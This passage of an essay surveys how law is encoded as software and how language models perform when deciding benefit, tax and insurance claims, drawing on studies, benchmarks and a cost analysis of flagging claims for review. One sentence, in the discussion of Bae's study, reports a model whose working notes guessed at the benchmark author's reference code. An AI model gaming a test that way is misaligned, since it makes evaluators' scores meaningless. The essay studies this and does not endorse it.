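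Merigoux and colleagues wrote a 3,500-line, computer-checked proof that the most delicate step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves the program's meaning. The proof leaves out some features of Catala, and the working translator is a separate program that the team compared with the proved one by eye. The proof also starts from the Catala code, which a person has to write from the statute, so it doesn't show that the code matches the statute.

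To see whether lawyers could check this human step, the team gave part of the American tax rule and its Catala version to 18 French law graduates who had never programmed. The team had reversed one comparison sign in the code. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging, given that the students had a two-hour introduction to a foreign tax rule. The other five would have certified an incorrect program, which is also a warning to any agency that counts a lawyer's signature as a test.

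### French benefits and the people who encode them

The same team then encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team also read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the programmers had left out an article that exempts one-child families in France's overseas territories from the income cap, so OpenFisca applied the cap to them. The project's maintainers corrected the code after the team reported the omission.

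*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes this as a bug in the family benefits fund's production software. Merigoux and colleagues themselves call OpenFisca the "official implementation", but the error they document was in the code behind the simulator. Some overseas families may have seen an estimate that was too low, though the finding does not show whether the fund also underpaid them. It does show that comparing outputs can miss an omission, since the team had already run its test cases and found nothing.

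Researchers who wanted to examine French housing benefit could not get the source code of Cristal, the program that calculates it. According to *Rules, Computation and Politics*, they wrote their own version from the letter of the law and took their questions to the ministry officials who had drafted it. They found three types of "micro-choices" that had gone unnoticed in the translation from law to program.

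Small choices like this come up in almost any encoding. To encode the American tax rule, Merigoux and colleagues had to decide how many days make two years and whether the seller must have owned the home and lived in it at the same time. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, encoded a Dutch insolvency rule under which the law presumes that certain deals made within a year before a bankruptcy were knowingly harmful to creditors. They had to decide where that year begins if the bankruptcy falls on 29 February, and chose 28 February. Such a choice can decide a case, although a reader of the statute would hardly notice that one was needed. They wrote no rules for terms that Dutch courts define case by case, such as "voluntary". For each of these terms, a language model compares the case with earlier judgments and gives the program a yes or no.

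Merigoux and colleagues describe how French agencies usually turn law into code. Lawyers write a specification in ordinary French, and the programmers who implement it often make these choices without going back to the statute. The specification tends to be incomplete or ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means. The lawyers also write as many test cases as the budget allows.

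Bovens and Zouridis saw the same shift at the Dutch student grants office, but here it happens in single lines of code. By indenting one line, a programmer settles the claim of every tenant in a hostel, and a single correction can repair every later decision. But a programmer may treat as a technical detail a choice that a caseworker would usually recognize as interpreting the rule, and the claimant has no way to learn that anyone made it. Publishing the code would help, but writing it together with the statute would help more, because drafters would notice the ambiguity while they could still change the words. Home Office officials who had helped draft the nationality act made much the same point to Sergot's team at a demonstration in January 1984.

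### Language models as programmers

Encoding law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15 percent of one section of the American tax code. Agencies would save a lot of time if a language model could write the first draft. In 2024 Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman tried this with seven states' rules for Medicaid and for SNAP, the US food aid programme. Georgetown University published their report, *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, in March 2025. They used GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, all long out of date. In four experiments the models answered questions about eligibility, summarised policy documents, extracted values such as income limits, and wrote code to decide whether someone qualified.

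In the question-answering experiment, two people rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the Digital Government Hub published the scores with the report. Answers about who is eligible for a programme in a given state averaged 4.5 for relevance and 2.0 for completeness, so they kept to the subject but left out conditions. This weakness matters for code because a program with a missing condition still runs, as OpenFisca's did. Kennan and colleagues concluded that models could help write code but needed outside knowledge and human checking wherever the policy had complex logic. No American agency published its eligibility code as open source at the time, so outsiders could not compare a model's program with the one an agency used to decide real claims.

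More recent work has focused on whether model-written code runs. Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code from French tax law, and 88.8 percent of it was syntactically valid, meaning that it obeyed the language's grammar. The code with the reversed comparison sign that Merigoux and colleagues showed to law graduates would also count as valid. Heydari and Leowald propose a stricter check, in which a separate program rejects code that contains contradictions or leaves some cases without a result, and the model then tries again. Code that passes is guaranteed to follow from the formalised rules. But both versions of Omar's heating grant would pass, because neither contains a contradiction or a gap.

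Researchers compare a model's program with an answer key, which they usually write themselves after reading the same law. If they misread the law and the model makes the same mistake, its program is still marked correct.

### Korean firms as an answer key

Bae's study of November 2026 tested a program against answers that companies had already published. Korean law gives small and medium enterprises advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and listed companies state in every annual report whether they have that status. Bae collected 10,901 such statements by 1,677 firms for the financial years 2015 to 2023 and wrote a program that decides the status from each firm's figures and the law in force. The program agreed with the statements in 89.1 percent of cases. About 66 percent of the statements claim the status, so assigning it to every firm would have matched about 66 percent of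 them.

How often Bae's program agreed with the firms depended more on a transitional provision than on using the right year's revenue ceilings. Korea replaced its old size test in 2015, but a provision in an addendum to the decree let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with the firms in 83 to 86 percent of cases without this provision and in 89 to 90 percent with it. Applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to all the earlier years hardly changed the agreement. Using the right year's law matters more for American income tax, because its amounts change every year. When Bae applied the previous year's law to 2,000 invented tax returns, the tax changed by at least 1 percent on half of them.

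The same addendum contains a real version of Omar's problem. Firms that outgrow the size limits normally keep their status for another three years. Under the addendum's second paragraph, the firms it protects do not count as small or medium under that grace period. This may mean that their three years start only when the protection ends, or that they never get the grace period at all. No court or ministry has decided which reading is correct. The two readings give opposite answers in 189 cases, and the firms' statements support the stricter reading in 130 and the more generous one in 59.

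Bae accepts that companies have no authority over what a decree means. But a firm that says it is no longer small gives up money by saying so, so its statement is fairly good evidence of how it understood the rule. There is more reason for caution about the data, because the lean towards the stricter reading appeared only after Bae corrected errors in them. In the first version, software had misread about 2 percent of the statements, and the split between the readings was close. A hand check of all 189 and a second reader who did not know Bae's answers support the corrected version.

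Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from missing facts. Bae examined 60 of the cases where the program and the firm disagreed. About 32 percent seemed to involve an ownership test that the program leaves out, and 27 percent a grace period that the firm had used up before the data begin. Some firms may also have misjudged their own status.

Bae then had four language models write the program, giving them different selections of the law. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show how much the choice of answer key matters.

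| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions that Bae's search tool selected for the date | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main articles for the date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Models score 5.0 percentage points higher with the search tool than with no law at all when measured against Bae's own program, but only 2.4 points higher when measured against the firms. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a model that copies Bae's program more closely loses marks against the firms wherever the program is wrong. Bae planned only one comparison in advance, between the search tool and the fixed list, and neither was better across all four models.

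Bae also read some of the code. A model wrote one program from current law alone, without access to the addendum. The program still gave protected firms the right status until 2018, because it applied the ordinary grace period to them. After that, its answers differed from the stricter reading. It would have passed tests that covered only the earlier years. In another response, on a German hospital rule, the model's working notes contained guesses about the benchmark author's reference code.

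### The menus of an American disability examiner

Code can also shape decisions that people still make. When someone claims disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration, an examiner follows five steps set out in regulation, from whether the claimant is working to whether they could do any other job. In December 2009 the agency announced the national introduction of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which takes examiners through these steps on a series of screens and produces the written explanation of the decision. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), each entry determines which questions appear next. For example, if the examiner enters that the claimant is working, eCAT displays questions about the work. Examiners said that this made it hard to miss a step. They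 also asked for a warning when entries on different screens disagreed about whether the claimant was working.

The explanation goes into the record that judges read on appeal. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that if eCAT doesn't let examiners follow a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning never reaches the court, and the judge cannot tell that the software left it out. His example is Rule 204.00. The Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) explains that this rule belongs to a set of guidelines the agency published in 1979 to make decisions at the fifth step more consistent. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on the rule by reconfiguring the software, without changing the regulation. Talbert thinks such changes may need the public notice and comment that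 American law requires for a new rule.

The word "inadvertently" weakens Talbert's example, because it suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. Examiners could also write in their own words. The Social Security Administration tells them in *Required Written Analysis for a Failure to Follow Prescribed Treatment Determination* (2024) to put that analysis in eCAT's findings-of-fact section. They could record reasons that no menu offered, but they could not use a rule that the software had blocked. Talbert has a stronger example from immigration detention, where the authorities removed the "release" recommendation from a risk assessment program. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

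Examiners did not always use the eCAT screens to reach their decisions. At one state agency, only one of four offices had received training from the eCAT team. The inspector general found that most examiners in the other three decided the claim first and then filled in eCAT to match, and that their explanations did not always include their full reasoning. A judge reading such a record would see five steps in order, though the examiner may not have followed them.

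The evidence on whether eCAT improved decisions is limited. A 2008 study at one office found no significant change in quality. The inspector general later looked at examiners who may decide claims without a doctor's signature and had been approving a larger share of them than the national average. In a sample of 500 cases, those who used eCAT were closer to the average, according to an extract in Social Security News. That suggests decisions varied less between examiners who used eCAT, but the average itself could be too high or too low.

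The agency is now moving to a newer program, the Disability Case Processing System. The Social Security Administration's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026), revised in October, mentions eCAT only for claims "previously processed" in it. The new system is meant to replace 52 separate state systems, according to the agency's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*. If its designers leave out an option, examiners across the country won't have it.

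## Language models as claims adjudicators

Instead of doing the work of encoding the rules, an agency can also give a language model the policy and the claim file and ask whether to pay the claim. The model will give an answer even on conditions that nobody has managed to encode, such as whether a treatment was necessary, but the agency gives up the rule engine's fixed list of tests.

### Who combines the answers

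*InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of test claims from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, includes a worked example about a health policy with a waiting period. The policy pays nothing for treatment during that period unless the cause was an accident or the insurer has waived the period. Someone has an accident during the waiting period and sends in a hospital bill for 24,000 yuan.

In one design, the model reads everything and answers "pay 7,000". In the other, the model answers only small true-or-false questions, and a fixed program combines the answers. The part of the program that deals with the event looks like this:

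```
covered event AND expenses reasonable and necessary
  AND (outside waiting period OR accident OR period waived)
```

The accident makes the last line true, so the claim passes and the program calculates the payment. The policy does not cover 2,000 of the bill, and another source has already paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The insurer pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, or 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000, provided that much remains under the policy's limit.

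The fixed program makes it possible to check how the answers are combined, so a claimant can see which answer led to the denial and dispute it. But the model still has to judge the "reasonable and necessary" item on the list, and the program doesn't make that standard any less vague.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes a variant for benefit claims in which the program is a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities that connect them. Doubt about someone's employment status would then appear as doubt about their eligibility. The proposal is untested, and Leonelli identifies converting ordinary prose into the network's fixed list of facts as an unsolved problem. Other designs use the language model for a narrower task. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on millions of old warranty claims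 to suggest a corrective action from the written description, so that adjusters could decide faster.

### InsClaimBench: 3,780 invented claims

To build the benchmark, claims experts and language models broke policy terms and insurance law into small conditions, such as whether an expense falls under an exclusion, and the experts wrote the formulas that combine them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote claim files to fit answers chosen in advance. It produced 375 base claims and 3,405 variants, each with some facts changed to flip a particular condition. The resulting 3,780 cases cover motor, property and health insurance and contain 86,656 conditions to judge.

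Six models judged each condition separately, with its text provided. In separate requests, they gave a verdict on the whole claim from the file alone, without the list of conditions or their earlier answers, so these verdicts test the first design.

| | Single conditions right | Every condition in a case right | The same, if errors were independent | Payout verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% | 80.05% |
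| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% | 79.29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 14% | 76.64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 13% | 74.23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% | 80.19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% | 77.46% |
| Four experts, on a sample | 93.99% | 92.46% | 24% | 96.79% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gets 95.48 percent of individual conditions right, but it makes at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of cases because each case has many conditions. The average is about 23 (86,656 conditions across 3,780 cases). If mistakes fell at random, the model would get all 23 right in about 35 percent of cases (0.9548²³), which is close to the measured 36.90 percent.

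The experts did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on single conditions but far better on whole cases, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a small share of cases. They got 6 percent of the conditions wrong, and all of those mistakes were in 7.5 percent of the cases. If those cases were of ordinary length, the experts got about four in five of the conditions in them wrong. Part of the reason may be that someone who misunderstands what happened in a claim will make several connected mistakes. But four wrong answers out of five is much worse than guessing on true-or-false questions, so I would be wary of the experts' 92.46 percent accuracy on whole cases. Errors in recording or scoring could also produce this pattern. DeepSeek shows the same effect in a milder form, with the lowest accuracy on single conditions but more whole cases right than Kimi.

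The comparison of verdicts is also uneven, because the experts had the text of the conditions and the calculation rules when they decided whether to pay, while the models had only the file. This may explain some of the gap between 80 and 97 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also give a rough idea of what a fixed program would add. In 5.05 percent of all cases, the model judged every condition correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. That is about one in seven of the cases in which it judged every condition correctly, and the experts' formulas would have decided all of them correctly. In another 48.20 percent of all cases, the model reached the right verdict despite misjudging at least one condition. Often the mistake would not have mattered, because a claim that fails on one ground fails regardless of the others, but it does matter if the insurer copies the wrong ground into its letter.

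The models had more trouble with amounts than with verdicts. The share of claims with both right ranged from 47.54 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 73.15 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark groups the conditions into three broad findings, on eligibility, on the event and its cause, and on coverage. When a changed fact should have reversed a finding that a model had got right, the model missed the change 29 to 40 percent of the time. Claims offices face this situation whenever a claimant sends in a corrected document.

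The scores may overstate how well the models would handle real files, which are messier, with missing pages and witnesses who disagree. They probably also understate what the best available models can do, because several of the six tested are small, fast versions, and by December 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered stronger models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) that the benchmark did not test. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on cases it had written, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the cases instead, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 percentage points on any type of insurance.

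### Claims with a fact missing

Every InsClaimBench file contains enough information to decide the claim. When a claim file lacks that information, the right verdict is a flag, but models have been poor at giving it. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote unemployment claims using the material that Colorado's labour department uses to train its adjudicators. In one, an employer has dismissed a worker for using drugs on the job. The law sets five requirements for such a case, and the researchers left out the evidence for one.

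Four AI platforms had the statute and the official guidance, but they mostly decided claims even when facts were missing, and their accuracy on those claims averaged 15 percent. More elaborate instructions to withhold a decision made them withhold decisions on clear cases too. A checklist worked better. The model first lists what the law requires, then looks for evidence on each item, and gives a verdict only if nothing is missing. With this method, accuracy over all claims, complete and incomplete, reached 89 percent.

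Old rule engines did this automatically, because a program stops when a field is empty. The checklist restores that behaviour, at least for facts that are clearly either present or missing. It helps less with another of the Colorado examples, in which a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour and the question is whether the cut was "unreasonable". Under the state's guide, adjudicators should consider the employer's finances, the economy and whether colleagues took the same cut. They must also judge how much of that information they need before they can decide.

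Agencies are trying these tools cautiously. Colorado has piloted some meant to help adjudicators rather than replace them, and New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more complete information when someone first files a claim.

### Exceptions to exceptions

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests models on nested exceptions like those in Omar Haddad's heating grant. The three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the rule engine they compare the models with, so they have an interest in the result. The 225 scenarios cover two requirements for British citizenship, a construction insurance policy and an invented law on spacecraft crews.

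The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. A pilot therefore meets the requirement if

(60 or over AND not orbital) OR 1,000 hours OR (500 hours AND licence)

A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through the middle branch. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot on every run, apparently because it tied the exemption for veterans to age. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and all seven mistakes were wrongful denials. Simpson and colleagues then ran each of those seven scenarios ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. The errors were systematic, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have corrected them.

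Simpson and colleagues tried to repair the fault with a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 hours, and its correct decisions fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. This was the only repair they tested on the full set, so the finding covers one model and one prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68 right with the plain prompt. An agency that rewrites a prompt to reduce one kind of error should still count the other kind afterwards.

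The engine's score of 225 out of 225 means very little, because the answer key came from the same rules that the engine runs.

### The same name, a different model

In April, Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests with the same prompt and model names. Claude Opus 4.6 improved to 67 correct out of 68 spacecraft scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 construction scenarios in March, missed none. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its results.

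Sonnet's change is small enough that it could be chance. Opus's change, after 70 failures in a row, is too large for that. It could come from the model or from something around it, and the test software has been unreliable before. Simpson and colleagues corrected one earlier result after finding that the software had cut off some answers, and withdrew another that they could not reproduce. The cause makes little difference to an insurer. An insurer that approved a system in March based on one error rate would have been running it in April with another, and would have known only if it had kept its test cases and run them again. With a rule engine, such a change would come from somebody editing the rules, which leaves a record.

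### How much the fixed program helps

A fairer test of the engine used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions written by other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text and the engine applied the rule. Together they got 900 of 949 cases right. Sonnet alone got 871, so the engine added about three percentage points.

Most of the gain came from two tasks. On whether evidence counts as hearsay, the score rose from 35 to 45 out of 47, and on a type of clause in loan agreements it rose from 16 to 27 out of 27. Both ask the model to combine several conditions, and Simpson and colleagues had picked them for that reason. They drew six of the other tasks at random. On those the engine added eight correct answers in 850 cases, which is less than one percentage point. (GPT-5.4 alone did far worse than Sonnet, but mostly because of the format of the questions.)

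A fixed program seems worth having when a rule has many parts or nested exceptions, as insurance policies and benefit laws usually do. It adds almost nothing when the hard part is interpreting a single clause, because the model still does that. Aethis is using the engine in a British immigration pilot, where the engine prepares assessments and solicitors decide.

### Reading a child welfare agency's notes

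Claim files are often long, repetitive and written for purposes other than deciding claims. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. Each family has a service plan with activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. Caseworkers record every call and visit in notes. The researchers used a model to classify whether each note showed work or progress on an activity in the plan.

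One of the researchers labelled 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand and asked agency staff about the unclear ones. The team measured agreement between the researcher and the model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 for cases that closed within 145 days, 0.402 for those that took between 233 and 387 days, and 0.470 for the longest. The notes were about equally long in all groups, but their content differed. Longer cases involved more courts, supervised visits and outside services, and the model tended to mark notes as relevant when they were not.

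The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on the agency's own computers, so the notes stayed there. It is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better model would surely agree with the researchers more often.

Moon and colleagues also found a problem that a better model would not solve. In the longest cases, fewer and fewer notes concerned the plan, because new problems had overtaken it. For example, a parent who is supposed to be building a better relationship with a child may be put under house arrest and unable to visit. A model would be correct to report "no progress", but the plan no longer fits the family, and a program that counts such reports could penalize the parent for not visiting. Caseworkers wanted help with these cases in particular, where somebody has to notice that the plan is out of date.

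### Stricter than judges

Lawyers have also studied what models do when a rule conflicts with sympathy for a claimant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to judges and law students. They varied how well the lower court's decision fitted precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the professional judges had been swayed by sympathy.

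Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a test that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges. In the test case, a passenger is badly hurt in a car accident and suffers $750,000 of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, and the judge must decide which applies. Half the versions are set in a Wyoming court, where a rule requires the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others are set in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties live.

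GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro picked the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy made no difference to either. Only older models without a reasoning step did worse than the judges, and the difference was small.

A judge who ignores Wyoming's rule has made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to identify under South Dakota's standard, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, because a judge may have had reasons to think that another state had the closer connection. They also point out that the law the two courts apply differs in substance as well as form, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of having a rule instead of a standard. A perfect score here is consistent with the 80 percent on InsClaimBench, because this dispute depends on one doctrine and a couple of undisputed facts, while an insurance claim in that benchmark has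 23 conditions.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did find unstable answers, but in cases on which appeal judges had split. People weighed the rule against the justice of the case, while the models hardly did. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents changed little.

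All three models are now old, though Posner and Saran's results suggest that newer ones follow the law more strictly. Posner is not sure this is a virtue. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are just as rigid and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

A benefit office wants income limits applied rigidly, but rigidity is a problem when a hardship clause applies. A model told to apply the law might uphold the fine of the Dutch driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing. If the same model were told to be fair, it might excuse him but also excuse the next driver, who saw the sign and had a sympathetic excuse.

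## Scores, thresholds and fraud flags

An office that isn't sure whether a claim is valid can still work out which verdict would do the least harm on average. It needs a probability that the claim is valid and an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does. The method comes from a 1970 article by C. K. Chow about machines that recognise patterns, such as printed letters, and can leave unclear ones unclassified. Engineers call this the reject option. Rejecting a case means leaving it undecided, so in a claims office it corresponds to a flag, not a denial.

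### Three verdicts from three costs

Let p be the probability that a claim is valid. A wrongful approval costs A, a wrongful denial costs D, and a review by a person costs R. Assume for now that reviewers always find the right answer. The expected costs are then:

```
approve:  (1 − p) × A
deny:     p × D
flag:     R
```

Approving costs no more than a review when (1 − p) × A ≤ R, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − R/A. Denying costs no more than a review when p × D ≤ R, or p ≤ R/D. The office flags every claim in between.

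Suppose a wrongful approval costs 1,000, a wrongful denial costs 4,000 because the family falls behind on its rent, and a review costs 50. The office should approve a claim if the probability that it is valid is at least 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95, and deny it if that probability is at most 50/4,000 = 0.0125. A claim with a 40 percent chance of being valid should be reviewed, because approving it costs 600 on average, denying it costs 1,600 and reviewing it costs 50. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for the simpler case in which both mistakes cost 1 and a review costs c, which makes the thresholds 1 − c and c.

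The two thresholds meet when R = A × D / (A + D), which is 800 in this example. Above that price, reviews are not worthwhile, so the office should flag nothing, approve claims with more than a 20 percent chance of being valid, and deny the rest. When both mistakes cost the same, this limit is half the cost of one mistake. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the same figure.

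Now suppose the payer doesn't bear the harm of a wrongful denial, as when an insurer's patient goes untreated, and counts that harm as 100 instead of 4,000.

| Cost of a wrongful denial | Deny | Flag | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | p up to 0.0125 | between the two | p from 0.95 |
| 100 | p up to 0.5 | between the two | p from 0.95 |

The payer now denies the claim that has a 40 percent chance of being valid, because denying it costs 40 on average and reviewing it costs 50. If a review cost more than about 91, the payer would flag nothing and deny every claim with less than a 91 percent chance of being valid. The model and its accuracy stay the same, so an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong, and would also have to ask who chose the costs and whose losses they include.

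The review cost of 50 covers an official's time but not the claimant's wait. If the delay costs the claimant another 150, the thresholds move to 0.8 and 0.05, and the office should flag fewer claims. Reviewers' mistakes have a similar effect. If they get 5 percent of valid claims and 5 percent of invalid ones wrong, a flag costs 50 + 0.05 × 4,000 × p + 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − p), or 100 + 150p, and the thresholds become about 0.78 and 0.026.

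### Calibration and coverage

These thresholds only work if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 95 percent of claims given a probability of 0.95 are valid. If a model gives 0.97 to a group of claims of which only 90 percent are valid, the office approves them expecting to lose an average of 30 per claim, but loses 100, twice the cost of a review. Such a model may still rank claims correctly. Halving all its probabilities, for example, would leave the claims in the same order, but none would reach 0.95.

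*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, which they rarely are. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones and proposed setting separate thresholds for different classes of case.

A model's estimates need to be accurate only near the thresholds. If the office approves everything above 0.95, it makes no difference whether a claim's true probability of being valid is 0.97 or 0.99. Accuracy is hard to check near the lower threshold of 0.0125, where the office needs to distinguish claims with a 1 percent chance of being valid from those with a 3 percent chance, since denying the second kind costs 120 on average. A sample of 100 denied claims would contain about one valid claim at the first rate and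 three at the second, a difference that could easily be luck. In a sample of 1,000, the counts would be about 10 and 30, which are easier to tell apart. Somebody therefore has to review a large random sample of the automatic denials.

Coverage is the share of claims that the software decides without a person. An office can make the automatic decisions more accurate by flagging more claims for human review, but each additional review prevents fewer mistakes.

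| Claims | Chance that each is valid | Wrongful approvals a review would prevent | Their cost | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 18 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 8 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 6 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

Reviewing the first 200 claims costs 10,000 and prevents 48 of the 62 mistakes. Reviewing the next 200 costs the same but prevents only eight more, so the office should stop at 80 percent coverage. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's general result. An accuracy figure for automatic verdicts therefore means little without the coverage, since this office could advertise 99 percent accuracy by flagging 400 of the 1,000 claims.

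### One hundred tax cases

Language models usually give an answer without a probability that an office could trust. One substitute is to ask the model twice and accept the answer only if both attempts agree. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured what this saves. In 100 invented cases, the model had to calculate a person's federal income tax from nine sections of the American tax code, which had been edited to remove ambiguities. An answer counted as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar.

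They then assign a dollar cost to each outcome. If the model refuses to answer, the cost is $270, which stands in for the price of a human expert. This is what the average American spends on filing taxes, according to the Internal Revenue Service. If the model sets the tax too high, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it sets the tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the true amount, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller shortfalls cost nothing.

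| | Always answers: right / wrong | Cost per case | Answers if two attempts agree: right / wrong / refused | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | $532.84 | 42 / 13 / 45 | $196.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | $304.29 | 66 / 12 / 22 | $94.20 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | $299.11 | 73 / 9 / 18 | $218.64 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | $6,431.84 | 41 / 17 / 42 | $3,472.29 |

All four models cost more than the human expert when they always answered, even though GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were right about three times out of four. Requiring agreement made all four cheaper, and the first three cheaper than the expert. But the margins of error are wide because a few large mistakes account for most of the cost. For GPT-5 with agreement the margin is plus or minus $270, so its improvement could be chance. DeepSeek-R1's margin is about $60, which leaves it clearly below $270. (All four models are long out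 of date, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.)

When two attempts had to agree, GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers than DeepSeek-R1 but cost more than twice as much, because each mistake was more expensive. Excluding refusals, GPT-5's nine mistakes cost about $1,890 each, while DeepSeek-R1's 12 cost about $290 each. Requiring agreement catches random errors but not mistakes that the model repeats, and the 17 mistakes that o3 made twice in the same way cost nearly $20,000 each.

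Requiring two attempts to agree can also waste money. In another test, Jurayj and colleagues gave the models a hand-written translation of the tax sections into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program, along with five similar cases already translated. The model only had to translate the facts of the new case. A single attempt by GPT-5 now cost $15.78 per case, with 86 right answers, nine wrong and five refusals. Requiring two attempts to agree cost $29.28, with 84 right, six wrong and ten refusals. The five extra refusals account for the entire $13.50 difference, so the three mistakes that agreement removed had added nothing to the cost. The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to two agreeing attempts, but its results table gives that figure for a single attempt.

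The study also measures the cost of errors to the taxpayer, so when the model sets someone's tax $3,000 too low, the treasury loses $3,000 but the study counts the cost as zero. A tax office using the same 100 cases to choose a system would want to assign different costs to errors and might choose a different system.

### Ninety right flags out of 585

Most offices receive far fewer fraudulent claims than honest ones, so a model that detects most fraud can still flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that detects 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones.

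| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15 percent. The model seems accurate because it catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags only 5 percent of honest claims, but there are so many more honest claims that most of the flags are wrong. For half the flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of honest claims. If 3 percent of claims were fraudulent and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 36 percent of the flags would be right.

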